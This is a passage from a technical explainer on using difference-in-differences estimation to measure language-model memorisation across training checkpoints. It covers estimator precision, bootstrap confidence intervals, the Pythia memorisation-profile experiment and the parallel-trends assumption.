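| 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0975 |

The best weight does at least as well as either standard estimator in every row. A researcher has to estimate it from the data, but Roth and Sant'Anna prove that in large samples the estimated weight gives the same precision as the best one. With two periods, the estimate comes from an ordinary regression of the later outcome on treatment, the earlier outcome minus its mean, and the product of the two. In their two-period simulations, with as few as 25 treated units, this estimator's standard deviation was never more than 2 per cent above that of DiD or the simple difference.

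The gain can be large in other fields. Roth and Sant'Anna reanalysed a training programme for Chicago police officers, which the city had introduced at randomly chosen dates, and obtained standard errors 1.4 to 8.4 times smaller than with Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. The possible gain here is much smaller. By the calculation above, the DiD standard error is at most 41 per cent larger than the best possible one unless the correlation is negative, and about 1 per cent larger at a correlation of 0.95.

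But if timing is not random and only parallel trends holds, the earlier gap may be a lasting difference between the groups, and $\beta = 1$ is the only weight that removes it completely. In the worked example, a weight of 0.95 gives an estimate of 75 − 0.95 × 50 = 27.5. If the gap of 50 is a permanent difference in difficulty, 2.5 of that estimate is bias, while the standard error falls only from 9.7 to 9.6. When scores are as strongly correlated as these, DiD loses little precision and is safer if the held-out set may differ from the training data.

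### Many cohorts

The memorisation profile needs an estimate for each cohort at every later checkpoint. The method of Callaway and Sant'Anna uses a separate comparison for each cell and keeps the baseline fixed along each row. In the invented three-cohort profile from the previous section, checkpoint 1,000 is the baseline for both the instantaneous effect of cohort 2,000 at checkpoint 2,000 and its persistent effect at checkpoint 3,000.

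Callaway and Sant'Anna state parallel trends for one period at a time: from each period to the next, the untreated outcomes of the two groups would have changed equally on average. Adding up these changes from $g-1$ to $c$ gives the assumption needed for longer intervals, because all the intermediate outcomes cancel:

$$\sum_{t=g}^{c} \big( Y_t(x; \infty) - Y_{t-1}(x; \infty) \big) = Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)$$

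Small departures from parallel trends can accumulate in the same way. If the trained texts would have improved by 2 points more than the held-out texts between each pair of checkpoints, the bias would be 2 points in the instantaneous estimate and 20 points in the estimate nine checkpoints later.

To summarize the cells, researchers can average the effects by time since training. In the invented profile, the three instantaneous effects of 6, 5 and 4 average 5. One checkpoint later, the two available effects are both 3, and two checkpoints later the only effect is 2. But these averages cover different cohorts, because the run ended before anyone could observe the last cohort again. Callaway and Sant'Anna suggest keeping the set of cohorts fixed. With only the first two cohorts, the average falls from 5.5 to 3 after one checkpoint, a drop of 2.5 instead of 2. The unbalanced comparison understates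 forgetting here because the last cohort, which had the smallest immediate effect, contributes only to the first average. Balancing uses fewer cohorts, so the result is less precise.

### Why not run one regression?

The single regression that economists used to fit to all groups and dates is a two-way fixed-effects regression. For language models it would be

$$Y_c(x) = \alpha_x + \lambda_c + \delta D_c(x) + \varepsilon_c(x)$$

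The terms $\alpha_x$ and $\lambda_c$ correspond to $a_i$ and $\lambda_t$ in the background section. $D_c(x)$ is 1 if the model has trained on $x$ by checkpoint $c$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\delta$ is meant to measure the effect of training. With one cohort, one held-out set and two checkpoints, $\delta$ equals the DiD estimate.

*Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2018) showed that, with several cohorts, the coefficient is a weighted average of every two-group, two-period DiD estimate that the data allow. Goodman-Bacon found that the coefficient is biased when effects change over time, because some of these estimates use already-treated units as controls. In language models, the effect of training on an example does change over time, because models forget.

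The invented profile shows how the bias arises. Suppose cohort 1,000 serves as the control for cohort 2,000 between checkpoints 1,000 and 2,000. Both cohorts share the general improvement, so it cancels. Training raises cohort 2,000 by 5. Over the same interval, the model partly forgets cohort 1,000, and the effect of training on it shrinks from 6 to 3, a fall of 3 relative to the general trend. The estimate is therefore 5 − (−3) = 8 instead of the true 5, because forgetting in the control group inflates the difference. If the effect on the control group had grown instead, the estimate would have been too low, and possibly negative.

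The regression mixes such comparisons with valid ones. If the three cohorts and the held-out set are all the same size, and the data include checkpoint 0, the regression gives these weights to the six effects:

| Cohort | $c$ = 1,000 | $c$ = 2,000 | $c$ = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 2,000 | | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3,000 | | | 0.3 |

Multiplying each effect in the profile by its weight and summing gives a coefficient of 4.9, compared with a plain average of 3.8. Instantaneous effects get more weight, and the residual effect on the first cohort gets a negative weight because that cohort is mainly a control at the last checkpoint. If that residual effect were 12 instead of 2, the plain average would rise to 5.5, but the coefficient would fall to 3.9.

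A larger held-out set reduces the problem. As the held-out set grows relative to the cohorts, the weights in this example approach 0.1 for each effect on the first cohort, 0.2 for each effect on the second and 0.3 for the effect on the third. None of these is negative, but they still come from the regression and not from a choice about which average effect to estimate.

Callaway and Sant'Anna use only untreated controls, which rules out these comparisons, and let the researcher choose the weights. The practical difference can be small. In their study of state minimum wages between 2001 and 2007, the regression gave a 3.7 per cent fall in teenage employment, and their preferred average across groups of states gave 3.9 per cent. The separate estimates also showed changes over time that a single coefficient could not. In Illinois, which raised its minimum wage in 2004, the estimated fall grew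 from 3.4 per cent in the first year to 13.6 per cent by the fourth. A memorisation profile is mainly used to study this sort of variation, between cohorts and checkpoints.

### Held-out or not-yet-trained examples as controls

The held-out set is not the only group that the model has yet to train on. At checkpoint 1,000, every cohort from later in the run is also untrained and could serve as a control. Callaway and Sant'Anna allow either choice. With not-yet-trained controls, the estimator becomes

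$$\big( \bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g) \big) - \big( \bar{Y}_c(G > c) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(G > c) \big)$$

where $\bar{Y}_c(G > c)$ is the mean over all examples that the model has not trained on by checkpoint $c$. This group includes the held-out set if there is one.

Later cohorts can be better controls than held-out texts. If developers shuffle the training data, chance determines whether an example comes early or late, whereas the held-out set may have been filtered differently. Roth and Sant'Anna describe a similar case in a study of US social security office closures. Some characteristics of an area predicted whether its office would close, but none predicted when, so areas with later closures made a more convincing comparison than areas whose offices stayed open.

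The disadvantage is that controls run out. In a run with 100 cohorts of 100 scored examples each, the tenth cohort has 9,000 later examples as controls at its first checkpoint, and the ninetieth has 1,000. By the final checkpoint the model has trained on everything except the held-out set, so without that set this method can't be used to estimate residual effects or any effect on the last cohort. The changing mix of controls also makes the columns of the profile harder to compare.

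The two choices rest on slightly different assumptions. With held-out controls, parallel trends has to hold only from each cohort's baseline onwards. Using the later cohorts as well requires that they and the held-out set were already moving in parallel before the model trained on those cohorts. This condition is stronger, but researchers can check it directly. Callaway and Sant'Anna advise against picking whichever version passes a statistical test, because selecting assumptions this way distorts the confidence intervals. They recommend deciding from knowledge of the setting, and they prefer never-treated controls when that group is large and similar to the treated units. Lesci and colleagues use the held-out set throughout.

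### Confidence intervals for a whole profile

A profile with 100 cohorts and 100 checkpoints after the starting one has 5,050 cells in which an effect is possible. If each cell has an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval, about 250 of the intervals will miss the true value on average, and a researcher looking for non-zero effects could find many that aren't there. The estimates are also correlated, because cells in the same row share baseline scores and cells in the same column share the held-out scores at that checkpoint. An unusual held-out sample can therefore shift a large part of the profile at once.

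Lesci and colleagues deal with both problems using the multiplier bootstrap from Callaway and Sant'Anna. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from sample to sample by repeatedly perturbing the one sample the researcher has. This one produces simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough that, in 95 per cent of samples, every interval contains its true value.

Let $\Delta_x = Y_c(x) - Y_{g-1}(x)$ be the change in one example's score, and let $\bar{\Delta}_g$ and $\bar{\Delta}_\infty$ be the mean changes in the cohort and the held-out set. The procedure, in the version without other variables, is as follows:

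1. Draw a random multiplier $V_x$ for every example, from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A common choice is −0.618 with probability 0.724 and 1.618 with probability 0.276.
2. Use the multipliers to compute a random shift for every cell of the profile:

$$s^*_{g,c} = \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{G(x) = g} V_x (\Delta_x - \bar{\Delta}_g) - \frac{1}{n_\infty} \sum_{G(x) = \infty} V_x (\Delta_x - \bar{\Delta}_\infty)$$

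3. Repeat the first two steps many times, for example 1,000. The spread of the shifts in a cell estimates its standard error, $\text{se}_{g,c}$. Callaway and Sant'Anna measure the spread by the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, divided by 1.35, the same distance for a standard normal distribution.
4. In each repetition, divide the absolute value of every shift by the standard error of its cell, and record the largest result in the whole profile.
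5. Find the value $q$ that 95 per cent of these maxima do not exceed. The interval for each cell is $\hat{\tau}_{g,c} \pm q \times \text{se}_{g,c}$.

Each example keeps the same multiplier in every cell within a repetition. If an unusual held-out text gets a large multiplier, it shifts every cell that uses it, so the simulated shifts have the same dependence across cells as the real estimates. Taking the largest shift in step 4 then accounts for the number of cells.

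The method also takes little compute, because the shifts use scores the researcher already has, without running the language model again. An ordinary bootstrap resamples the examples with replacement, which can leave a small cohort with none. The multiplier version avoids this by keeping every example and changing only how much each one counts.

A single interval uses 1.96 as the multiplier of the standard error. For 5,050 independent estimates, the multiplier $q$ would be about 4.4, and dependence between the estimates lowers it. The worked example has an estimate of 25 and a standard error of 9.7, so an ordinary interval runs from 6 to 44 and excludes zero. With a $q$ of 4.4, it runs from −18 to 68 and includes zero. A profile that shows only significant cells can therefore omit an effect that would be significant if tested alone, and a blank cell does not mean that the effect is zero.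 Averaging cells, for instance by time since training, recovers some of the lost precision.

The theory behind these intervals assumes a large sample and a fixed number of periods. With thousands of cells and only about 100 examples per cohort, $q$ depends on the far tails of the distribution, where the approximation is least reliable. Examples may also come in related groups, such as sequences cut from the same document. Callaway and Sant'Anna handle this by drawing one multiplier for each group instead of each example, which works if there are many groups. Drawing by group does not account for the dependence of all examples on the same model parameters. The intervals describe the uncertainty from scoring a sample of texts with one model. A second training run could have a different profile even if both sets of estimates were perfectly precise.

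## The Pythia experiment

Lesci and colleagues applied the DiD estimator to Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI released for studying training. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public data in the same order. Each model has 154 public checkpoints, and a script reconstructs the contents of every training batch.

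### Models and data

Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run took 143,000 steps. The text came from the Pile, a curated collection of English documents. EleutherAI trained each model size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a version without near-duplicates. Lesci and colleagues used the models trained on the deduplicated version because repeated texts could create misleading patterns in the results.

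The deduplicated Pile has 207 billion tokens, so these runs go through it about one and a half times. The main analysis covers only the first pass, since an example has a single treatment step only until the model meets its text again. Lesci and colleagues put the end of that pass at step 95,000. (At 2.1 million tokens a step, 207 billion tokens would last slightly longer, until about step 98,700.)

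Before training, the developers joined documents end to end, with no marker between them, and cut the result into sequences of equal length. One training example can therefore contain the end of one document and the start of another, and a long document is spread over several examples. The profile describes effects on these sequences rather than on whole articles or books.

The study covers six of the eight sizes: 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.4B, 6.9B and 12B. Lesci and colleagues dropped the 2.8B model because they found a possible mismatch between its released checkpoints and the order of its training data. Such a mismatch would ruin the estimates. For example, if the records place a sequence at step 40,500 but the model trained on it at step 10,000, the baseline checkpoint at step 40,000 already includes the effect, and subtracting that baseline removes most of it. The study also omits the 1B model,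 without explanation.

### The procedure

A reader could repeat the main analysis as follows:

1. Divide the first 95,000 steps into 95 cohorts of 1,000 batches, to match the spacing of the checkpoints. Each cohort contains 1,024,000 sequences.
2. Pick 10 batches at random from each cohort and 10 sequences at random from each batch. This gives 100 examples per cohort and 9,500 in total. Lesci and colleagues sampled 14,300, because an appendix also covers the rest of the run.
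3. Draw 2,000 held-out sequences from the Pile's validation split, after tokenising and packing it like the training data. Pythia has no official held-out set, but its developers confirmed to Lesci and colleagues that they had not trained on this split.
4. Load the checkpoint at step 0 and every 1,000th step up to 95,000, which makes 96 checkpoints, and record the log-likelihood of every sampled sequence at each one.
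5. For each cohort $g$ and each checkpoint from $g$ onwards, compute the DiD estimate, using the checkpoint 1,000 steps before $g$ as the baseline. This produces 4,560 estimates per model.
6. Compute simultaneous confidence intervals with the multiplier bootstrap, and count an estimate as significant if its interval excludes zero.

Step 4 scores about 2.3 billion tokens per model, less than 1 per cent of the number in the training run, and needs no gradients. Lesci and colleagues used a single server with one A100 graphics processor. According to the instructions published with their code, *memorisation profiles*, the raw results take up to 80 gigabytes of disk space for each model size. The validation split no longer seems to be officially available online, so they uploaded a copy. They also uploaded the estimated profiles, so other researchers can reanalyse the results without running a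 model.

### Results

Instantaneous effects were larger in bigger models. They also rose and fell with the learning rate, which in Pythia increases during a warm-up of about 1,500 steps and then decreases along a cosine curve. The effects were weaker during the warm-up than just after it, and they weakened later in training.

Larger models also retained more. Lesci and colleagues averaged the persistent effects by the number of steps since training and found none in the 70M model. In the other models, the average declined at first and levelled off after about 25,000 steps, or 52 billion tokens. As noted in the previous section, the averages along this plateau come from different sets of cohorts. Seventy cohorts have a checkpoint 25,000 steps after their treatment step, but only the first twenty have one 75,000 steps after it.

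By step 95,000, many cohorts no longer had a significant effect. The last cohorts had the largest effects, a pattern that Lesci and colleagues call a recency effect. These residual effects were measured at the checkpoint at the end of the first pass. The Pythia models that people download were trained for another 48,000 steps.

The plots in Lesci and colleagues show roughly how large the effects are. Their scales are marked from 0.02 to 0.1 for instantaneous effects, up to 0.05 for average persistent effects, and up to 0.04 for residual effects. The text defines the outcome as the log-likelihood of a whole sequence, but these numbers are plausible only as averages per token. Whole-sequence log-likelihoods differ between texts by hundreds, and a study with 100 examples per cohort could not detect an effect of 0.1 amid that variation. On the per-token reading, an effect of 0.1 makes each correct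 token about 10 per cent more probable on average, and an effect of 0.02 about 2 per cent.

The profiles of different models also resembled each other. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each pair of profiles, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

| | 160M | 410M | 1.4B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 160M | | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
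| 410M | | | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1.4B | | | | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| 6.9B | | | | | 0.94 |

Lesci and colleagues conclude that a developer could predict memorisation in the 12B model from the 410M model, which has about a thirtieth of the parameters. The two smallest models are poor predictors, but earlier research found that their training was unstable, so this may be specific to Pythia.

A high correlation means that two profiles have a similar pattern, but the effects may differ in size. If every effect in the 12B model were twice the corresponding one in the 410M model, the correlation would be exactly 1. Some of the agreement may also arise because the study scored every model on the same sequences. A cohort whose 100 sampled texts happen to be unusual could stand out in all six profiles. Drawing a new sample for each model would show how much the shared sample contributes to the agreement.

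### The learning-rate explanation

Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both the shrinking instantaneous effects and the recency effect. The higher the rate, the further each update moves the parameters, so the model learns more from the current batch and overwrites more of what it learned before.

The body of the paper calls this a hypothesis, but the abstract says that memorisation "is determined by data order and learning rate". The experiment does not establish the stronger claim, because it did not vary the learning rate independently. After the warm-up, the learning rate falls steadily while the model's general ability rises, and any quantity that changes steadily over training would correlate with the effects. The rate rises only during the warm-up, which covers one full cohort and about half of the next. The first cohort is also unusual because its baseline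 is the untrained model.

The recency effect may have a simpler cause, which is that fewer batches come after the last cohorts to overwrite what the model learned from them. This would favour late cohorts even if the learning rate never changed. Comparing early and late cohorts the same number of steps after the model trained on them could separate the two explanations. If the learning-rate hypothesis is right, late cohorts should keep a larger share of their initial effect.

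The learning rate also complicates the comparison between model sizes. Biderman and colleagues list a peak rate of 0.001 for the 70M model and 0.00012 for the 12B model, about an eighth as high. The 12B model still had larger instantaneous effects, so the learning rate cannot explain that difference. But a high rate should speed up forgetting, so the lack of a persistent effect at 70M may be partly due to the model's learning rate rather than its size.

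Stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the learning rate schedule. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, trained models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters and measured the final model's loss on each training batch. All batches came from the same distribution, so a lower average loss on batches from one part of the run means that the model retained more of that data. When the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 per cent of training, the final model did best on batches from before the drop, even though it had seen other batches more recently. When the rate instead fell linearly to zero, the model did best on batches from shortly before the end of training.

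Bergsma and colleagues explain this using the optimiser, AdamW, which shrinks all parameters slightly at every step (weight decay). The final parameters are then a weighted sum of all the updates made during training, in which the update at step $i$ has the weight

$$c_i = \eta_i \lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j \lambda)$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$, $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay and $T$ is the last step. A high learning rate at step $i$ increases the weight of that update, and high learning rates afterwards reduce it, which matches both parts of the hypothesis. But weight decay has the same influence as the learning rate, and changing either one, or the batch size, altered the retention curve in similar ways. The formula also overstates the importance of early updates, which lose more influence than it accounts for as the parameters change. The learning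 rate therefore probably explains part of Pythia's profiles, but the schedule in that suite cannot show how much.

### Limits of the measurements

Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the "instantaneous" estimates include some forgetting. If a high learning rate speeds up both learning and forgetting, the estimates may understate how much more a model learns from each batch early in training.

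Researchers can see how a model changes between saved checkpoints by resuming training from one of them and keeping every intermediate state. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes doing this for selected parts of a run to test a different measure of influence, which approximates an example's contribution from widely spaced checkpoints. The approximation was less accurate early in training, when the parameters change more between checkpoints. DiD does not rely on that approximation, but a gap of 1,000 steps also covers more change early in training. Repeating the training across one such gap in Pythia would take less than 1 per cent of the original training run.

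The study also has limited power to detect small effects. With the standard error and multiplier from the previous section's invented example, an estimate would have to exceed 43, or about 0.02 per token, to be significant. That threshold is not small compared with the effects in the published plots. Lesci and colleagues say that the model appears to have forgotten many cohorts by step 95,000, but it may have retained a little of each. The result for the 70M model is more informative because it averages over cohorts, but it does not rule out a small effect either. Plots that show only significant estimates can also make effects look too large, because an estimate is more likely to pass the threshold if random error has pushed it up.

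Lesci and colleagues propose using the instantaneous estimates to choose the sample size. Training on a batch should always have some immediate effect, so a researcher can check how many examples per cohort are enough to detect it.

All six models belong to one family and were trained mainly on English text, in the same order and with the same type of schedule. The experiment includes only one run of each size. More Pythia runs with different random seeds now exist, and profiling them would show which features recur across runs.

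### The disagreement over data order

Biderman and colleagues had already used the same family of models to test whether an example's position in training affects memorisation, and concluded that it has little impact. They had expected the model to memorise later data more. For every training sequence, they gave the 12B model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. They counted the memorised sequences in each group of 512 and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a constant rate. The counts fit this distribution very well, both with and without deduplication.

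Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the studies used different measures and statistical methods, and there are good reasons to think both contribute. A residual effect of 0.04 per token would make a 32-token continuation about 3.6 times as probable, a change that exact extraction would usually miss. A model can also complete text that is boilerplate or has near-copies in the data, regardless of when it trained on one particular copy.

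The statistical test was also poor at detecting trends. Biderman and colleagues used a quantile-quantile plot, which sorts the counts by size before comparing them with the Poisson distribution, so the order of the groups does not affect the result. A strong trend would still be visible, because it would spread the counts out more than a Poisson distribution allows, but a moderate one would not. For example, if the average number of memorised sequences per group rose steadily from 4.5 at the start of training to 5.5 at the end, an increase of 22 per cent, the variance of the counts would be 5.08 instead of 5. That difference is almost impossible to see on a plot. A regression of the counts on position in training would detect the trend easily, since a full run has about 286,000 groups.

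Later work on log-likelihood supports the view that order matters. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports a correlation between training order and likelihood in more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, with p-values of at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. These p-values are strong evidence of a correlation, but they don't measure its size. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), by the lead author of the Pythia paper and a different group of co-authors, states that data from later in training has a larger influence on a model's behaviour. That claim is compatible with the earlier finding if the influence rarely changes which passages a model can recite.

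Another challenge to the 2023 result came from exact extraction. Leybzon and Kervadec (2024), in *Learning, Forgetting, Remembering*, tested about 1.2 million sequences on 112 checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. The final model could complete 26,423 of the sequences, and half of these first became extractable in the first 6 per cent of training. Leybzon and Kervadec conclude that models memorise a higher proportion of their data early in training.

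However, their method records when the model could first complete a sequence, but doesn't link this to the step at which the model trained on it. If the data were in random order, the model had seen well under a tenth of the sampled sequences by that point. It must then have been able to complete many of the others before reaching them, probably because they were predictable or it had trained on near-copies. The study gives evidence about when extraction becomes possible, but it does not measure the effect of an example's position.

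The three groups also give different advice on where to put sensitive text. Lesci and colleagues recommend early batches, to give the model time to forget it. Leybzon and Kervadec tentatively recommend the middle of training. Biderman and colleagues do not expect position to reduce memorisation, but they too favour early placement, because it lets developers notice a problem before the run ends. Early placement is better supported, but a particular password or address may still be extractable even if the average effect on log-likelihood is smaller.

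### Data for a new study

Later applications of the DiD estimator to other language models are hard to find. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses regression discontinuity, a different method from economics. It ranks word fragments by when a tokeniser would add them to its vocabulary, and compares those just inside the size limit with those just outside.

A new DiD study would need three things from the developers of a model:

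- **Closely spaced checkpoints.** There must be one from before the model trained on each cohort, and enough afterwards to follow the effect.
- **The exact data order.** Publishing the training data is not enough. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) lists public training datasets for Pythia, OLMo, OpenLLaMA and StarCoder. Such a dataset lets researchers test extraction, but they cannot assign a treatment step without knowing what was in each batch.
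- **Clean held-out data.** These texts should come from the same sources as the training data and go through the same processing, and the model must never have trained on them.

The recorded data order is worth checking before the experiment starts. If it is right, the scores of a batch should rise more than those of held-out texts between the checkpoints just before and after its recorded step. The same test at other steps could reveal a mismatch like the one suspected in the 2.8B model.

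Pythia still meets all three requirements. The original Pile may be another source of held-out data for the models trained on it. Biderman and colleagues report that it contains 334 billion tokens, but training used about 300 billion, so the models may never have seen the rest. If the shuffle determined which sequences were left over, those sequences would be a random sample from the same distribution as the training data. However, the original Pile contains more duplicates.

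OLMo is the best-documented newer option. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B from step 1,000 to step 928,646, and of OLMo 3 from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of its first training stage, some only 1,000 steps apart. The research on fine-tuned models described above used the training order of OLMo models, and *Train Once, Answer All* reproduced the data order of an OLMo 2 model, so the training order is available for at least part of the family.

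OLMo's data order is not random throughout, however. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes OLMo 2 7B as having a first stage of 3,896 billion tokens, followed by a separate mid-training stage. The simplest design would cover only the first stage. Suitable held-out data is harder to find. Texts published after the training data was collected are certain to be new to the model, but they may differ from the training texts in ways that affect their trend. Researchers could instead use later cohorts as controls, but not to estimate residual effects.

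Apertus, from a group of Swiss research institutions, and Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, also publish training data and intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could use either to extend the evidence beyond Pythia if they can reconstruct the exact batches and find suitable held-out texts.

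## Parallel trends and no anticipation in model training

The DiD estimator recovers the effect of training only if parallel trends and no anticipation both hold. Economists usually defend these assumptions using what they know about a policy and the people it affects. For a language model, the defence depends mostly on how the developers chose the held-out texts and ordered the training data.

### Parallel trends by design

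A text's untreated change between two checkpoints, $Y_c(x; \infty) - Y_{g-1}(x; \infty)$, is how much its score would change if the model never trained on it. Suppose developers collect a pool of texts, set some aside at random and shuffle the rest. A training cohort and the held-out set are then random samples from the same pool, so their untreated changes have the same expected value. Parallel trends requires only this equality, as Lesci and colleagues point out. It can hold whether scores rise quickly, stall or fall, and even if hard texts improve more slowly than easy ones, because both groups have the same expected mix of hard and easy texts.

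Shuffling only makes the cohorts comparable with one another. Comparing them with the held-out set also requires a random split between trained and held-out examples. If developers did both, the simple difference between trained and held-out scores is already unbiased, and DiD mainly improves precision, as described earlier. If the split was not random, the parallel trends assumption needs a separate justification.

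### Held-out texts of a different kind

In the Pythia experiment by Lesci and colleagues, the models trained on deduplicated data, but the held-out texts came from the original Pile. This is one of the mismatches mentioned in the background section, and it means the estimates depend on parallel trends holding between two slightly different collections.

A small calculation shows when such a mismatch causes bias. Divide all texts into two kinds, A and B. Let $p_g$ and $p_\infty$ be the shares of kind A in the cohort and in the held-out set, and let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the average untreated changes of the two kinds. The bias in the DiD estimate is the difference between the groups' average untreated changes:

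$$\big[p_g d_A + (1 - p_g) d_B\big] - \big[p_\infty d_A + (1 - p_\infty) d_B\big] = (p_g - p_\infty)(d_A - d_B)$$

The bias is zero if the two groups have the same mix, or if both kinds of text improve by the same amount. Suppose that boilerplate such as software licences makes up 1 per cent of the training texts and 5 per cent of the held-out texts. Between two checkpoints early in the run, the log-likelihood of boilerplate would rise by 135 without training on it, and that of other texts by 35. The bias is then (0.01 − 0.05) × (135 − 35) = −4, so the estimated effect is 4 too low. Later in the run, the model may already predict boilerplate well. If boilerplate now improves by only 10 while other texts still improve by 35, the bias is +1. The same mismatch can therefore make estimates too low in one part of a memorisation profile and too high in another.

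Challenge sets are a more extreme case. Developers pick these texts because models find them difficult, so almost all of the held-out set is of one kind, while almost none of the training data is. The bias is close to the full difference in learning speed. Lesci and colleagues say that parallel trends might hold even here, because the two groups need only improve by the same amount on average.

The parallel trends assumption cannot hold over a whole training run. An untrained model gives hard and easy texts almost the same score, so if the challenge set scores lower at the end, the gap must have opened during training, and the trends were not parallel while it did. The assumption is easier to defend over a short interval late in the run, once the gap has mostly stopped growing.

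Renson, Dukes and Shahn (2025), in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies*, rule out parallel trends in some cases. In the remaining cases, parallel trends hold if and only if the confounders have the same additive association with the untreated outcome before and after treatment. For the challenge set, the confounder is difficulty, so parallel trends require difficulty to lower the score by the same amount at both checkpoints.

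### Planned data orders

Developers often save their best data for the end of training. OLMo 2, for example, has a separate mid-training stage after its main one. Suppose such a stage contains a lot of mathematics and the held-out set consists of ordinary web pages. As the model trains on mathematics, it also gets better at mathematical text it has never seen. If scores would rise by 50 on unseen mathematical texts and by 20 on web pages over an interval, the DiD estimate is 30 even if training on each example had no effect on that example's score.

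This bias can be absent from the checkpoints before the stage begins. Mathematical texts and web pages may improve at the same rate for many checkpoints and diverge only when the data change. Renson and colleagues list a similar situation among those that rule out parallel trends: unmeasured factors confound the later outcome but not the earlier one. A held-out sample from the same source as the late-stage data avoids the problem, provided developers set it aside at random.

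A planned order can also depend on the model's own scores, as when a developer picks the next batch from texts that the current checkpoint predicts badly. Part of a low score may be temporary, because recent updates happened to push the model the wrong way on that text, and that part would recover without any training on the text. DiD counts this recovery as an effect of training. Economists see the same pattern in job-training programmes, whose participants tend to enrol just after their earnings fall.

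Fenaroli (2026) works through a model of this kind in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*. Let $d$ be the gap between the selected and unselected groups in the temporary part of the outcome at selection, and suppose a share $\rho$ of it survives from each period to the next. The selected group then gains $-(1-\rho)d$ relative to the unselected group in the first period after selection and $-\rho(1-\rho)d$ in the second. If the selected texts are temporarily 10 points too low and half of that persists from one checkpoint to the next, they recover 5 points by the next checkpoint and another 2.5 by the one after. Waiting between choosing the texts and training on them would reduce the bias, as long as the baseline checkpoint comes after the wait.

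### The choice of scale

Two groups can have parallel trends on one scale but not on another. The table shows two groups of texts that the model has not trained on. For simplicity, every token in a group has the same log-likelihood.

| | Log-likelihood per token | Change | Probability per token | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out texts | −4 to −3 | +1 | 0.018 to 0.050 | +0.031 |
| Texts due for training | −3 to −2 | +1 | 0.050 to 0.135 | +0.086 |

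The groups' log-likelihoods move in parallel, so DiD correctly gives an effect of zero. But the probability rises by about 0.03 in one group and about 0.09 in the other, so DiD on probabilities gives an effect of roughly 0.05 for training that never took place. This happens because adding 1 to a log-likelihood multiplies the probability by about 2.7, which raises it more for the group that starts higher.

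Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, worked out when this problem disappears. They asked when parallel trends holds for every strictly monotonic transformation of the outcome, meaning every rescaling that keeps the order of the values. The answer is that the entire distribution of untreated outcomes has to move in parallel, not only its mean. Write $F_{d,t}(y)$ for the share of group $d$ with an untreated outcome of at most $y$ at time $t$. Parallel trends holds on every scale if and only if

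$$F_{d,t}(y) = \theta\, G_t(y) + (1 - \theta)\, H_d(y)$$

for some $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The distribution $G_t$ changes over time but is the same in both groups, and $H_d$ differs between groups but never changes.

With $\theta = 1$, the groups have identical distributions at each time, as they do under random assignment. With $\theta = 0$, neither group's outcomes would change without treatment, which is false of a model in training. Values in between describe a mixture. In an example from Roth and Sant'Anna, half the workers have earnings that follow the same path in both groups, and the other half have constant earnings that differ between the groups. In both groups, average earnings rise by 10.47 and average log earnings rise by 0.50. Something similar could happen with texts if the two collections differed only in material that the model had finished learning, but it would be a coincidence.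 If the outcomes are normally distributed in every group and period, the mixture is impossible, so either the groups have identical distributions or their outcomes would not change without treatment.

So the choice of scale doesn't matter for parallel trends if the held-out set was chosen at random. With any other held-out set, a researcher has to argue that trends are parallel for the particular outcome being measured. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometric literature, warns that the right scale will often not be obvious. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees that the gap between two collections stays constant in log-likelihood. It also matters whether the outcome is the total log-likelihood of a text or the average per token. If two texts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens both improve by 0.02 per token, their totals rise by 20 and 40. Pythia's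 sequences all have the same length, so the two measures give equivalent results there.

Exact extraction is an exception because its outcome has only two values, so replacing 0 and 1 with other numbers just changes the units. Parallel trends can still fail if one group would have become extractable faster than the other.

Researchers can sometimes see from the data that the scale matters. If the whole distribution moves in parallel, the distribution that the training texts would have had without training equals their earlier distribution plus the change among the held-out texts. Suppose that 2 per cent of the training texts start in the lowest range of scores, while the held-out share in that range falls from 6 to 3 per cent. Without training, −1 per cent of the training texts would then be in that range afterwards, which is impossible. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to minimum wages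 in US states. For 2007 to 2015 it implied negative numbers of workers earning about 5 to 7 dollars an hour, and they rejected the hypothesis that parallel trends held on all scales (p < 0.001). For 2010 to 2015 they could not reject it (p = 0.29), though this does not establish that the scale was irrelevant.

### Anticipation through repeated text

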